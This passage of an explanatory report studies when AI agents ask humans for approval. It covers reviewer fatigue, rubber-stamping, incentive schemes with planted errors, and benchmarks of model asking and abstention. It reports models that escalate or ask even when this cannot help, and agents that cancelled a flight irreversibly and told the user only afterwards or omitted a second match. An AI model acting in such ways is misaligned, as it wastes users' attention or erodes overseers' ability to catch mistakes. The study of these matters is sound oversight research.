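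Raising the stakes of every action has a much weaker effect:

| Stakes of every action | Full price of a question | Threshold | Best ask rate | Best ask rate if the catch rate stayed at 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | $2.76 | 0.076 | 24% | 56% |
| $500 | $14.93 | 0.053 | 47% | 96% |
| $5,000 | $136 | 0.0503 | 49.7% | 99.6% |

Higher stakes make each question more valuable, but they make the user's lapses more harmful in the same proportion. Only the $2 becomes less important. The ask rate therefore approaches 50% but never passes it, so the agent should not ask about every action even if all of them are extremely dangerous. The prediction that higher stakes call for more questions still holds, but an agent whose stakes are all high already may have little room to ask more.

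### Attention as a shared resource

An agent that weighs only its own question ignores the harm that asking it does to the answers to other questions. *The security cost of cheap user interaction* (2011) described this problem for computer security. Every false alarm or unnecessary prompt harms everything else that needs the same person's attention, and whoever sends the prompt doesn't bear that harm. One remedy the paper discusses is a Pigovian tax, a charge equal to the harm done to others. In the example with free questions and $50 stakes, the right charge is $1.35 per question.

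When many agents each send the same user a few of these requests, each agent can treat the catch rate as fixed, because its own requests barely change it. If a question costs $2 and the stakes are $50, the share of actions the agents ask about is 37% instead of 24%, and the net saving falls from about $29 to $22 per 100 actions.

In the model of Wang and colleagues, a question can delay other agents but not mislead them, because every answer is correct. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, show how delay alone can reduce checking. Their reviewers work through a queue of AI drafts, and every hour spent on one draft holds up the rest. If θ is the cost of an hour of the reviewers' time, K the loss from an error that gets through, and κ the speed at which checking removes errors, a draft is worth checking only if its chance of error is above

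θ/(κK).

Reviewers check a draft only if its chance of error is above a threshold, and they stop once the remaining chance has fallen to that threshold. In one worked example, risky drafts become more common. They take longer to check and create more repair work, so the queue grows and θ, the value of reviewers' time, rises from 0.43 to 1.32. This raises the threshold from 0.106 to 0.329, so a draft with a 20% chance of error, which reviewers would have checked before, now goes through unread. The model doesn't include fatigue, so reviewers check less only because their time has become more valuable.

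### Simulations of a tiring reviewer

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated how fatigue affects a reviewer of coding-agent actions, such as installing a package or deleting files. Turan labelled 42 of the 125 actions safe and 83 dangerous enough to need approval or blocking. Fixed rules scored the risk of the clear cases and a language model scored the rest. Every action that reached a chosen risk score went to the simulated reviewer. The reviewer made no mistakes for the first 10, 25 or 50 reviews, depending on the run, and then its reliability fell by two percentage points per review until it reached 20%.

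| Reviews before reliability falls | Safest ask rate | Dangerous actions let through at that rate | Dangerous actions let through when asking about everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

If the agent rarely asks, it carries out dangerous actions that nobody has reviewed, but if it asks too often, reviewing safe actions tires the reviewer before some of the dangerous ones arrive. When the reviewer was perfect and a missed catastrophe counted as 50 times as bad as a false alarm, the best policy was to ask about almost everything.

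Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to human data, and points out that the result follows from this assumption. The rates of 64–72% also reflect an unusually dangerous set of actions, two-thirds of which needed a human. In ordinary work, where most actions are safe, the best rate would probably be much lower.

Turan credits the idea to Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*. Their simulated expert improves at first and then tires. On one curve, accuracy rises from 90% to 100% and then declines towards 70%. Only the cases the expert handles add to the workload, which resets each session. They trained a system to decide whether to hand over a case based on both the case itself and the expert's workload so far. It was more accurate than systems that treated the expert's accuracy as constant, when both handed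 over the same share of cases. The curves follow psychological research on fatigue but, like Turan's, are simulated.

When an expert needs to warm up, the first few questions are worth more than their own answers, because each one also improves the next answer. Once the expert begins to tire, the agent may do better to save its questions for harder cases later in the session.

### When checking does not pay the reviewer

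Even a fresh reviewer may have little reason to check. Suppose a proper check costs the reviewer $3 in time and catches 90% of wrong actions, and the reviewer bears the full $50 loss from each one that gets through. If all the requests look alike, checking is worth the cost only when more than 3/(0.9 × 50) = 6.7% of the proposed actions are wrong.

In the workload with error probabilities from 0 to 0.1, 7.5% of the actions sent for review are errors if the agent asks about the riskiest half of its actions, 6.7% if it asks about the riskiest two-thirds, and 5% if it asks about all of them. The reviewer checks every request as long as the agent asks about no more than two-thirds of its actions, and at two-thirds catches 80% of all errors. Above that rate, the reviewer is better off approving everything unread, and so catches no errors.

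If the agent counted the $3 of reviewer time in its own rule, it would ask only when the error rate e is above 6.7%, which is the case for a third of its actions, and every request would be worth checking. Rubber-stamping makes sense when the agent treats the reviewer's time as free, or when the reviewer bears only part of the loss. An employee who bears $20 of the $50 loss gains from checking only when the error rate is above 16.7%, so in this workload that employee never checks, whatever the ask rate.

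Reviewers also check a better agent less. If an upgrade halves every error probability, never more than 5% of the actions the agent asks about are wrong, and a reviewer who bears the full loss stops checking. Errors then get through in 2.5% of actions, up from 1% when the old agent asked the reviewer about two-thirds of its actions. Yet the average cost per action falls from $2.50 to $1.25, because the reviewer's saved time is worth more than the extra errors cost. Checking a better agent less can therefore be the right choice, provided that whoever skips the check also bears the loss.

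*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) examines workers who don't bear the whole loss. Each worker can do a task alone, hand it to an AI, or hand it over and check the result. The benefit of checking is proportional to the AI's error rate, but the effort isn't. So if two workers differ slightly in their ability to check, one may check carefully and the other not at all.

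In their model, a better AI can also make the finished work worse. Suppose a worker checks AI work too poorly for checking to be worthwhile. The worker succeeds 75% of the time alone, values success 14 points more than failure, and would give up 2 points to avoid the effort of doing the task. If the AI succeeds 55% of the time, handing over the task saves 2 points of effort but loses 0.20 × 14 = 2.8 points from the lower chance of success, so the worker does it alone. If the AI improves to 65%, that loss falls to 1.4 points, so the worker hands the task over and the success rate falls from 75% to 65%. This suits the worker but not an employer who cares more about the result.

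### Paying people to check

An employer could pay reviewers a bonus for each correct output, but the bonus needed to keep them checking grows as the AI improves. If a check costs the reviewer 50 cents and catches 90% of errors, the bonus must be at least $0.50/(0.9p), where p is the AI's error rate. That is $5.56 when the AI is wrong 10% of the time and $55.56 when it is wrong 1% of the time, and the employer pays it on almost every output. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if payment is based only on accuracy, the pay needed to keep people checking grows without limit as p approaches zero.

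Their solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error and the bonus is $11.11, checking earns the reviewer an average of 0.05 × 0.9 × $11.11 = 50 cents per output, however good the AI is. This works only if reviewers can't tell the planted errors from the rest. If planting errors means sending extra requests, those requests also use up some of the attention the scheme is meant to protect.

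Yin and colleagues built on work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's summary, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may respond to the rising cost of vigilance by dropping human checks or choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. Oversight is cheaper when the AI is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, because people then know which tasks to check. An agent that can identify its doubtful actions has the same advantage.

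### Effort and authority

How hard people work also depends on who has the final say. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models a firm in which an employee and an AI both look for a good project. The AI discovers what the projects are worth with probability E. The employee does so with a probability equal to their effort, which is a burden to them. The firm and the employee want partly different things. The employee's favourite project gives the firm a share α of the most it could get, and the firm's favourite gives the employee a share β of the most they could get. Whoever has authority picks their own favourite if they know which it is, and otherwise accepts the other's recommendation.

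In a simple version of the model, the employee's effort is 1 − E if the AI has authority and 1 − βE if the employee has authority. A better AI reduces effort in both cases because the employee's own findings matter less. The reduction is smaller when the employee has authority, because relying on the AI then means accepting a project they like less.

Set α at 0.9 and β at 0.5, and count the firm's best possible result as 1. Without an AI, the employee makes full effort and the firm gets 0.90. With an AI that succeeds half the time, the results are:

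| Who decides | Employee's effort | Firm's average result |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.50 | 0.725 |
| Employee | 0.75 | 0.80 |

Adding this AI makes the firm worse off under either arrangement. If the AI has authority, it must succeed about 89% of the time for the firm to do as well as it did without one.

When effort responds this strongly, the firm may prefer an AI that is less reliable than the best it could build. It may even gain from an AI whose recommendations the employee dislikes and works harder to avoid, which Athey and colleagues call antagonistic. If effort responds only weakly, a better AI always helps. We can't tell from the model which case is more common.

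The employee in this model looks for an answer instead of checking one, but a request for approval creates a similar temptation to make less effort, because the human can easily rely on a good proposal from the agent. Giving the human the final say reduces this loss of effort but doesn't eliminate it.

### AI reviewers that check everything or nothing

Reviewers can also choose how thoroughly to check. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who decides how many minutes to spend on a draft. Each extra minute of checking is less likely to reveal an error than the last. In the main example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, repairing it takes 10, and a missed error counts as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error.

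The reviewer should spend about 12 minutes on each draft if 10% of drafts are wrong, and about 4 minutes if 2% are. Either way, 0.85% of drafts go out with an error. A more accurate drafter therefore saves the reviewer time but doesn't improve the final work until its error rate falls below 0.85%, at which point the reviewer should stop checking.

Trusting the drafter too much does more damage than trusting it too little. A reviewer who still checks but thinks errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes per draft but misses more errors, so the total loss, including those errors, is 33.5 minutes higher. A reviewer who thinks errors are ten times more common than they are loses only 7 minutes.

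Lijo tested parts of the model on AI reviewers. Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked briefs that each contained nine figures from company filings, and some of the briefs had one planted error. Under the instructions, each lookup counted as 3 minutes lost and a missed error as 10 hours lost. Checking all nine figures therefore counted as 27 minutes lost, which was worthwhile if more than 27/600 = 4.5% of briefs contained an error.

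When the reviewer knew the true error rate, it made either no lookups or all nine in 96% of 120 reviews. At an error rate of 2%, it checked nothing in three-quarters of the reviews. At 5%, it checked every figure in 54% of them, and at 10% or more it always checked every figure. It switched from checking nothing to checking everything close to the break-even point between the two, but checking part of a brief would sometimes have been better. A single lookup caught about a third of the planted errors, so at an error rate of 5% the total would have been about 23 minutes with one lookup, compared with 27 for checking everything and 30 for checking nothing.

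In another test, 30% of the briefs contained an error, but the instructions gave the rate as 3%. The reviewer made no lookups in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of briefs went out with a wrong figure. When the instructions gave the true rate, no wrong figures went out. The false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per brief, but the missed errors added 135 minutes. A warning to treat the stated rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the rate unverified but still checked nothing.

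The experiment used one model that was given explicit costs, so it shows how an AI reviewer applies the arithmetic, not how people behave. A reviewer who isn't told the error rate would first have to estimate it. Lijo calculates that a reviewer needs to check about 67 drafts without finding an error to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 4.5%, and 352 to be as confident that it is below 0.85%. An agent can't build up such a record with a reviewer who approves its work without reading it.

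## Do AI models ask more when mistakes cost more?

Under the asking rule, an agent should ask more, or at least no less, as the stakes rise. AI models mostly do ask more, but how much more varies widely between models and often has little to do with the stated costs.

### Changing one feature of a request

In one scenario from *DelegationBench*, a user asks an agent to clean up generated files in the Downloads folder. In one version, the proposed action moves a thumbnail to the Trash, where the user can restore it for 30 days, and in the other it deletes the thumbnail permanently. The benchmark has 156 short scenarios, and 96 of them form 48 matched pairs like this one. Twelve pairs vary how serious a mistake would be, 12 vary whether the user can undo the action, 12 vary whether the user asked for it, and 12 vary whether other people will see the result.

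Ten models judged every scenario five times. Each time they could act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse. The middle columns below show how far each model's rate of acting fell, in percentage points, when the stakes rose or the action became irreversible. The last two columns show how often each model asked the user when judging a proposed action and when doing the task itself.

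| Model | Higher stakes | Irreversible | Asks when judging | Asks when doing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.0 | 63.3 | 23.3% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 46.7 | 60.0 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 60.0 | 45.0 | 17.5% | 12.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.7 | 46.7 | 19.2% | 15.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 40.0 | 63.3 | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 60.0 | 16.7 | 15.8% | 4.6% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.3 | 16.7 | 10.0% | 0.4% |
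| Qwen 3.6 27B | 41.7 | 26.7 | 23.4% | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 15.0 | 36.7 | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.0 | 20.0 | 47.5% | 4.2% |

Ten models and 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility give 240 comparisons. The model acted less often in the riskier version in 141, equally often in 98, and more often in one. This is good evidence that models act less often when the risk is higher, as predicted.

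The scenarios don't quantify the harm of a mistake or the burden of a question, so the asking rule can't determine how much each model should have changed its rate of acting. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite didn't change its rate in any of the 12 stakes pairs, but that isn't necessarily a mistake. A large rise in stakes can leave the right decision unchanged, as in the example of the $50 and $5,000 hotel rooms.

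A model that acts less often doesn't necessarily ask more often, because it may refuse instead. When GPT-OSS-20B didn't act, it asked for permission 38% of the time and refused 27% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite asked for permission 77% of the time.

All ten models responded most strongly to whether the user had requested the action. When the user had asked for something narrower, such as reviewing the calendar instead of changing it, the models acted less often, by 78 to 100 percentage points. Whether other people would see the result made little difference.

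### Pairs that changed more than the stakes

A review found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes or reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. On the remaining pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes fell from 41.7 points to 12.0, so most of its apparent sensitivity came from the flawed pairs. Those pairs had hidden part of the Claude models' response, which rose from 46.7 points to 76.0 for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 65.0 to 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. In every remaining stakes pair, Opus 4.8 always acted when the stakes were low and never when they were high.

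Only 11 clean pairs remain for the two features together, and the 12 original stakes pairs came from just three kinds of situation, so the figures for individual models could easily be different with other scenarios.

Another part of the benchmark tests whether models react to alarming words instead of actual consequences. Its 24 scenarios vary the wording and the consequences separately, for example by pairing "permanently delete" or "remove" with either a disposable cache file or a thesis. Across six groups of scenarios, the wording changed how often the models acted by 1 to 10 percentage points, averaged over the ten models, and the consequences changed it by 1 to 94 points. The consequences mattered at least as much as the wording in every group.

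### High agreement without any response

Many tests score a model's decisions about when to ask by how often they match people's. Three computer-science students labelled the 156 scenarios in *DelegationBench*, and at least two of the students chose the same response for 149 of them. *DelegationBench* also presents a crude keyword rule. The rule requests a missing fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases, asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the user's instruction, and otherwise acts.

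This rule agreed with the students on 69.1% of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. Yet its decision changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models' rates of acting moved in the expected direction in 22 to 34 of them. The author wrote the rule after seeing the scenarios, to show how little an agreement score can reveal, so it isn't a serious alternative to the models.

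The rule can score well because agreement counts each scenario separately, and the students' label often stayed the same within a pair. In ten of the stakes pairs, both versions had a majority label. In nine of those pairs, the students would have held back in both versions, and in the tenth they would have acted only in the low-stakes version. An agent that never acted would therefore match them on whether to act in 19 of these 20 scenarios while ignoring the stakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, the model that did not respond to stakes, had the highest agreement, at 73.4%.

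The students' labels also cast doubt on the strongest response to stakes, in which a model goes from always acting to never acting as stakes rise. If people would ask even when little is at stake, that model probably asks too little when stakes are low. But there were only three students, and they often disagreed with each other, so their labels aren't enough to determine where the threshold should be.

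### Judging an action and doing the task

In the matched pairs, the model judged a proposed action. *DelegationBench* also turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools. In these tasks, the model had to work out the action itself and could ask the user a question at any point.

Every model asked less often when doing the tasks than when judging. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's ask rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%, and Gemini 3.6 Flash's fell from 40.0% to 6.7%. These two models asked the most when judging, but they asked less than every Claude and GPT-5.6 model when doing the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate changed least, from 19.2% to 15.8%.

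The experiment doesn't show why. The tasks hid the proposed action, never mentioned permission and used a different reply format, and any of these could have lowered the ask rate. Whatever the cause, the low ask rate limits what we can infer about working agents from the responses to stakes in the table. If half the tasks were the riskier versions, an agent that asked in 4.2% of all tasks could have asked in at most 8.4% of the riskier ones.

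When a model asked a question, the experimenters told it to go ahead. The model then acted in 117 of the 120 cases where it had simply asked for permission, but in only 65 of the 107 where it had asked something else, such as a question about timing or a choice between alternatives. Questions that need a second exchange take more of the user's time, which is a reason to ask fewer of them.

An agent can also notice the danger too late. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should carry out one task and hold back on the other, which differs in a single detail. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of pairs. Some agents took an irreversible step before recognising that they should have stopped. For example, when a user wanted to cancel a flight and rebook a window seat on the next one,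 agents cancelled first and then found no suitable seat. They reported the problem in their final message, when the user no longer had a flight.

Even when models only judge actions, the format of the question can affect their answers as much as the stakes do. In *DelegationBench*, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of acting varied by up to 52.5 points across five equivalent formats, about as much as it changed when the stakes rose. Claude Opus 4.8's rate varied by only 4.2 points across the formats.

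The models differ most when they have to decide for themselves how much a risk matters, and clear rules remove most of this variation. Three of the models also worked under written policies, such as one that let them reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee and the meeting wasn't in a protected time slot. Their scores, which average accuracy on cases where they should act and accuracy on cases where they should ask, were between 97.3% and 100%. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite was one of the three, so its flat response to stakes doesn't come from a general inability to follow rules.

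### How cautious models are when nobody states the costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured that default caution. They had eight models predict recorded human decisions, such as whether a hotel guest would cancel or which of two films a user would rate more highly. The accuracy note with each case didn't mention costs, so each model had to make its own assumptions about them when choosing whether to act or escalate.

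If we treat a model's implicit threshold, the accuracy at which it escalated half the time, as the minimum confidence in the asking rule, 1 − c/L, we can work out how many times worse than an escalation each model treated an error:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Implied cost of an error, in escalations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
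| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | no finite value |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | no finite value |

If a model's threshold is over 100%, the straight line fitted to its choices implies that it would escalate more than half the time even if its predictions were certain to be right. The harm an error would do can't justify this, however great, because there would be no errors to prevent.

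Model size doesn't explain the differences. The larger Qwen model was 25 points more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was 38 points less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. Replacing one model with another from the same family could therefore sharply raise or lower the ask rate, even if the work and the stakes stayed the same.

A model's confidence in its own accuracy didn't predict its threshold either. The models' average estimates of their accuracy ranged from 76% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Mixtral 8x7B, while their true accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%. Four models, including Qwen3.5-9B and Mixtral 8x7B, were overconfident in 75% to 92% of conditions. Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-5-mini were underconfident in most conditions.

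These biases can add to the effect of a poor threshold or offset it. Qwen3.5-9B had a low threshold and overestimated its accuracy by up to 41 points, and both errors made it act too readily. Mixtral 8x7B was even more confident on average, but its extremely high threshold made it escalate more. A sensible-looking ask rate may therefore come from two large errors that happen to cancel out on one kind of work.

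Six of the models also faced cases with lives at stake, in which they predicted what people would want a self-driving car to do in an unavoidable accident. They escalated in 68% to 98% of these cases. Qwen3.5-9B predicted correctly about 61% of the time, which is above its usual threshold of 56%, so it would normally have acted in most cases, but it escalated in 68%. The stakes could explain this, but so could the lack of a right answer, which is how DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju interpret the high rates.

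### Telling a model what a mistake costs

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then told two of the models that a wrong action cost four times as much as an escalation. The right policy is to escalate when the stated accuracy is below 75%. The table gives the share of decisions that followed this policy:

| Model | No cost given | Cost given | More reasoning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 62.0% | 63.9% | 61.9% | 78.8% |
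| GPT-5-mini | 64.7% | 75.8% | 73.2% | 87.1% |

Qwen3.5-9B made almost no use of the cost unless it could also reason before deciding. When it reasoned without being told the cost, its predictions were more accurate but it escalated less, so its decisions were no better overall. GPT-5-mini's decisions improved somewhat when it was told the cost, perhaps because it always does a little reasoning. Both models still made many wrong decisions that required only a simple comparison with 75%. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B to write out the calculation removed nearly all of its errors.

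The experiment doesn't show whether the models weighed the stated cost or simply became more cautious when costly errors were mentioned. Both started with thresholds well below 75%, so either change would have improved their results. A better test would include Llama 3.3 70B, which should escalate *less* when it learns that an error costs only four times as much as an escalation. It would also vary the cost, to see whether a model that escalates more at four to one escalates even more at ten to one.

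Experiments on question answering do vary the cost, though they let the model abstain instead of asking a human. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models 1 point for a right answer and none for abstaining, and deducted between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong answer. Abstaining gives up the chance of a point, while a wrong answer loses that point and the penalty as well. A model should therefore abstain when its chance of error is above

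1/(1 + penalty).

This threshold, the highest chance of error at which a model should still answer, is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 1% for a penalty of 100. But the ten models, which included Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5-mini, kept answering almost everything as the penalty rose. On a set of very hard exam questions with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini's stated confidence averaged 67%, but it needed at least 91% to justify answering. Only 26% of its decisions matched what the rule required given its stated confidence. An instruction to use that confidence when deciding made almost no difference. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) found that 11 leading models also almost never abstained at any penalty from 1 to 100.

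Other models do respond to the stakes, but by the wrong amount. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) describes a case study by Kalai and colleagues in which four leading models abstained more as the required confidence rose. At required levels of 75% and 90%, all four still scored worse than if they had abstained on every question.

Moon's own experiments, on 12 versions of small open models, show how easily an experimenter could mistake general caution for a response to the stakes. Telling the models to reply with either an answer or "I abstain" raised the share of abstentions from 20% to 91%. Raising the required confidence from 50% to 90% then changed that share by less than one percentage point. Without that instruction, the models abstained slightly less when the required confidence was higher. For up to 40% of the questions, a model's choices at different confidence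 levels were inconsistent, for example abstaining at one level but answering at a stricter one.

GPT-5-mini took the cost into account in DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment but ignored it in another. A likely reason is that they supplied the accuracy and made the decision a separate step. According to Moon, Wu and colleagues had also found that models chose better when they made the decision on its own or worked through it in stages. But the small models barely responded to the required confidence even when Moon told them the probability that their answer was right.

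Abstaining is an imperfect stand-in for asking, because asking a human can still lead to a right answer and because a model may have learned from other tests that guessing is better than leaving a blank. These results count against the idea that models adjust to a penalty for mistakes stated in a prompt, but they don't measure how often the same models would ask a user who was ready to help.

### What the newest models have shown

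The most recent evidence mainly concerns doubt. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to do tasks such as cancelling a named passenger's flight. In some runs, the search results showed one matching reservation but gave a count of two. When there was only one match, 36 earlier agents cancelled or took another permanent action in 80% of runs on average. When a second match was counted but not shown, they still did so in 54%. Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 astra and GPT-6.1 sol took a permanent action in at least 96% of runs with one match, and never when a second was counted or listed.

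That is a large improvement in telling clear requests from doubtful ones, but we can learn little from it about the effect of stakes, because the action was permanent each time. Thirteen of the earlier agents were also tested with an undo tool, and those that had held back now acted more, as the theory predicts. But 12 of the 13 acted despite the count of two matches, and 11 of those 12 told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted, so many users would not have known there might be a mistake to undo.

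When the search listed both records, 31 of the 36 earlier agents were also more willing to email a record's details to someone than to take the permanent action. For Qwen3.5-27B, the rates were 60% for emailing and 6% for the permanent action. This fits the theory if emailing the wrong record does less harm than, say, cancelling the wrong flight. But nobody can take back an email containing a stranger's details, and if the agents overlooked that, the result doesn't fit the theory.

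The three newest models clearly stop when they find a reason for doubt. Zhao and colleagues did not run them on the version with an undo tool, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would stop less often when a mistake is easy to fix.

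## Do AI models heed the price of a question and the quality of the answer?

Under the asking rule, an agent should ask less when the price of a question rises or the human becomes less reliable. The small open models in the main experiments mostly don't adjust to either change, even when the prompt states both the price and the human's reliability, but at least one stronger model makes similar choices almost perfectly.

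### A quiz with a paid expert

You et al. gave seven open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, 2,291 multiple-choice questions on the sciences, humanities and social sciences. For each question, a model could pick one of four options or consult an expert. A right answer earned 1 point, whether it came from the model or the expert. Consulting the expert deducted a fixed 0, 0.1 or 0.2 points, plus one of six waiting penalties between 0 and 1.5 points. The expert's stated accuracy was 60%, 80% or 95%. Every model faced every question under all 54 combinations of fixed deduction, waiting penalty and accuracy.

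A wrong answer forgoes 1 point, so L = 1 and the basic rule is to ask when

confidence < expert's accuracy − total fee,

which is the baseline in the paper. To apply it, the researchers measured each model's confidence separately, using the probabilities it gave the four options when no expert was on offer, and calibrated these on other questions.

At the highest waiting cost, asking the expert deducts more than the one point a correct answer earns. The model then scores at most −0.5 if the expert answers correctly, but 0 if it answers wrongly itself. Asking therefore always scores lower than answering alone, so this test doesn't depend on the confidence estimates. The models still asked on 20.8% to 94.1% of trials, depending on the model.

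Less extreme changes in price and accuracy also had little effect, or the wrong one. The table shows changes in the ask rate, in percentage points:

| Change | Test | Implied by the rule | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting cost from 0 to 0.1 | Main quiz, 7 models | −15.6 to −10.1 | −0.6 to +14.4 |
| Expert accuracy from 60% to 95%, with free help | Main quiz, 7 models | +42.0 to +72.4 | −4.3 to +5.6 |
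| Waiting cost raised to 1.5 | School science questions, 3 models | −41.8 to −14.5 | falls of at most 2.1 |
| Waiting cost raised to 1.5 | Trivia without answer options, 8 models | −100 to −15.8 | −6.6 to +2.4 |

The models also responded weakly to price in the trivia test, where they could call a larger model as a tool, so the weak response isn't limited to multiple-choice questions. But how often they asked when the cost outweighed the benefit depended on the questions. At the highest waiting cost, Gemma-4-E4B asked on 56% of trials in the main quiz but on only 12% of the school science questions.

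When help was free, no model asked far more often if the expert was 95% accurate than if the expert was 60% accurate. Four of the seven models asked slightly less often with the better expert, and the largest increase was about a tenth of what the rule implies. A model that aimed for the right answer and gave little weight to points would have asked far more often with the better expert.

The models seem to have reacted more to the mention of a penalty for waiting than to its size. Four of them asked 12 to 14 percentage points more often when waiting lost them 0.1 points. In another version, waiting carried no penalty, but telling the models that the expert would reply after 0 seconds still raised the ask rate in five of the seven, by up to 23 percentage points. In a version of the trivia test, the prompt gave the expected delay, and each second of it took 0.01 points off the score. Phi-4-mini's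 ask rate fell from 69% to 30% as the delay grew to 20 seconds, but was back up to 71% at 150 seconds, when even a right answer from the expert meant a net loss of half a point.

All seven models asked more often when they were less confident, even after adjusting for the penalty for waiting and the expert's accuracy. When waiting carried no penalty, they asked on 38% to 98% of the questions in their least confident tenth and on 0% to 52% of those in their most confident tenth. An agent like this would ask less as it became surer of its answers, as it should, but it would hardly change how often it asked if its user became busier or less reliable.

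### Where the choice goes wrong

You et al. tested whether the models could do the arithmetic by removing the quiz questions and giving only the model's accuracy, the expert's accuracy and the price. If the model's accuracy is 60%, the expert's is 80% and the price is 0.3 points, asking earns 0.5 points on average and answering earns 0.6, so the model should answer.

The models nearly always read the expert's accuracy and the price correctly, and they identified the larger of two numbers at least 98.5% of the time. But they chose the better action on only 58.5% to 69.0% of trials. Always asking or always answering would have scored 50%. When the prompt supplied the expected score of each action, the models chose correctly on 83.4% to 99.7% of trials. This suggests that most of the difficulty was in combining the numbers, although some models also misread their own stated accuracy, and the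 worst identified it correctly only 54% of the time.

The quiz results may underestimate what the same models can do with reasoning on, because the researchers had switched off the models' reasoning mode, which makes even a subtraction harder. In DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju's experiment, Qwen3.5-9B made almost no use of a stated cost unless it could reason first.

But arithmetic doesn't fully explain the models' behavior. Even when the quiz prompt stated the expected score from consulting, so that the models had no subtraction to do, all seven asked more often once waiting carried a 0.1-point penalty, with increases of 0.7 to 12.0 percentage points. In three models, adding a table with the model's confidence and the expected score from consulting lowered the accuracy of their own answers to school science questions by 6 to 36 percentage points. Adding unrelated text of the same length had a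 much smaller effect.

The researchers also copied internal activations from a run with a waiting cost into a run of the same question without one. In Qwen3-4B and SmolLM3-3B, this reproduced the cost's effect on the choice between asking and answering. The cost therefore did affect these models' decisions, but in the wrong direction. Fine-tuning made choices like these much less wasteful, so the weakness isn't a fixed limit of small models.

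Deducting points for each question is also an unusual way to tell a model that somebody is busy. A model could ignore a 0.1-point penalty but ask less when its user writes that they are about to board a plane, and the quiz doesn't test this. In ordinary work, though, an agent usually has to infer how much a question would burden the user, which is harder than reading a stated penalty.

### A robot that can ask why it failed

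Pathak and Krishna tested the same choice on a more practical task. Their simulated robot drops an object or cannot find it, and must work out why before trying a repair. Every repair uses one retry, a wrong repair uses L more, and a question carries a penalty of c. The scripted human's replies are again right 80% of the time, unhelpful 15% of the time and wrong 5% of the time.

Let p be the chance that the robot's own diagnosis is right. Acting costs

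1 + (1 − p)L

on average. If the robot asks, it makes a wrong repair when the human names a wrong cause, or when the reply is unhelpful and its own diagnosis is wrong. Asking therefore costs

c + 1 + 0.05L + 0.15(1 − p)L.

Setting the two equal and solving for p gives the confidence below which the robot should ask:

p* = (0.80 − c/L)/0.85.

With L = 10, the threshold is 0.82 at a price of c = 1, 0.50/0.85 = 0.588 at c = 3, and 0.24 at c = 6. At c = 8 or more, even a robot that is always wrong would gain nothing by asking.

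In the formula, c/L shrinks towards zero as wrong repairs become more expensive, so the threshold levels off at 0.80/0.85, or about 0.94. When the price of a question is 3, the threshold is 0.906 if a wrong repair costs 100 and 0.938 if it costs 1,000. The limit is the human's accuracy when they name a cause, because 80 of every 85 such replies are right.

Six open vision-language models with 7 to 16 billion parameters then made the choice. From camera images alone, they identified the cause of a dropped object about a third of the time, which is worse than always guessing the most common cause. A robot that is right 32% of the time should ask at any price below about 5.3. The table shows what the models did with dropped objects when the prompt stated the costs. The extra cost is in retries, compared with always asking at a price of 3 and never asking at a price of 10:

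| Model | Ask rate at price 3 | Ask rate at price 10 | Extra cost at price 3 | Extra cost at price 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100% | 100% | 1.3 | 6.3 |
| Pixtral-12B | 100% | 100% | 3.6 | 8.5 |
| Cosmos3-Nano | 100% | 100% | −0.1 | 5.2 |
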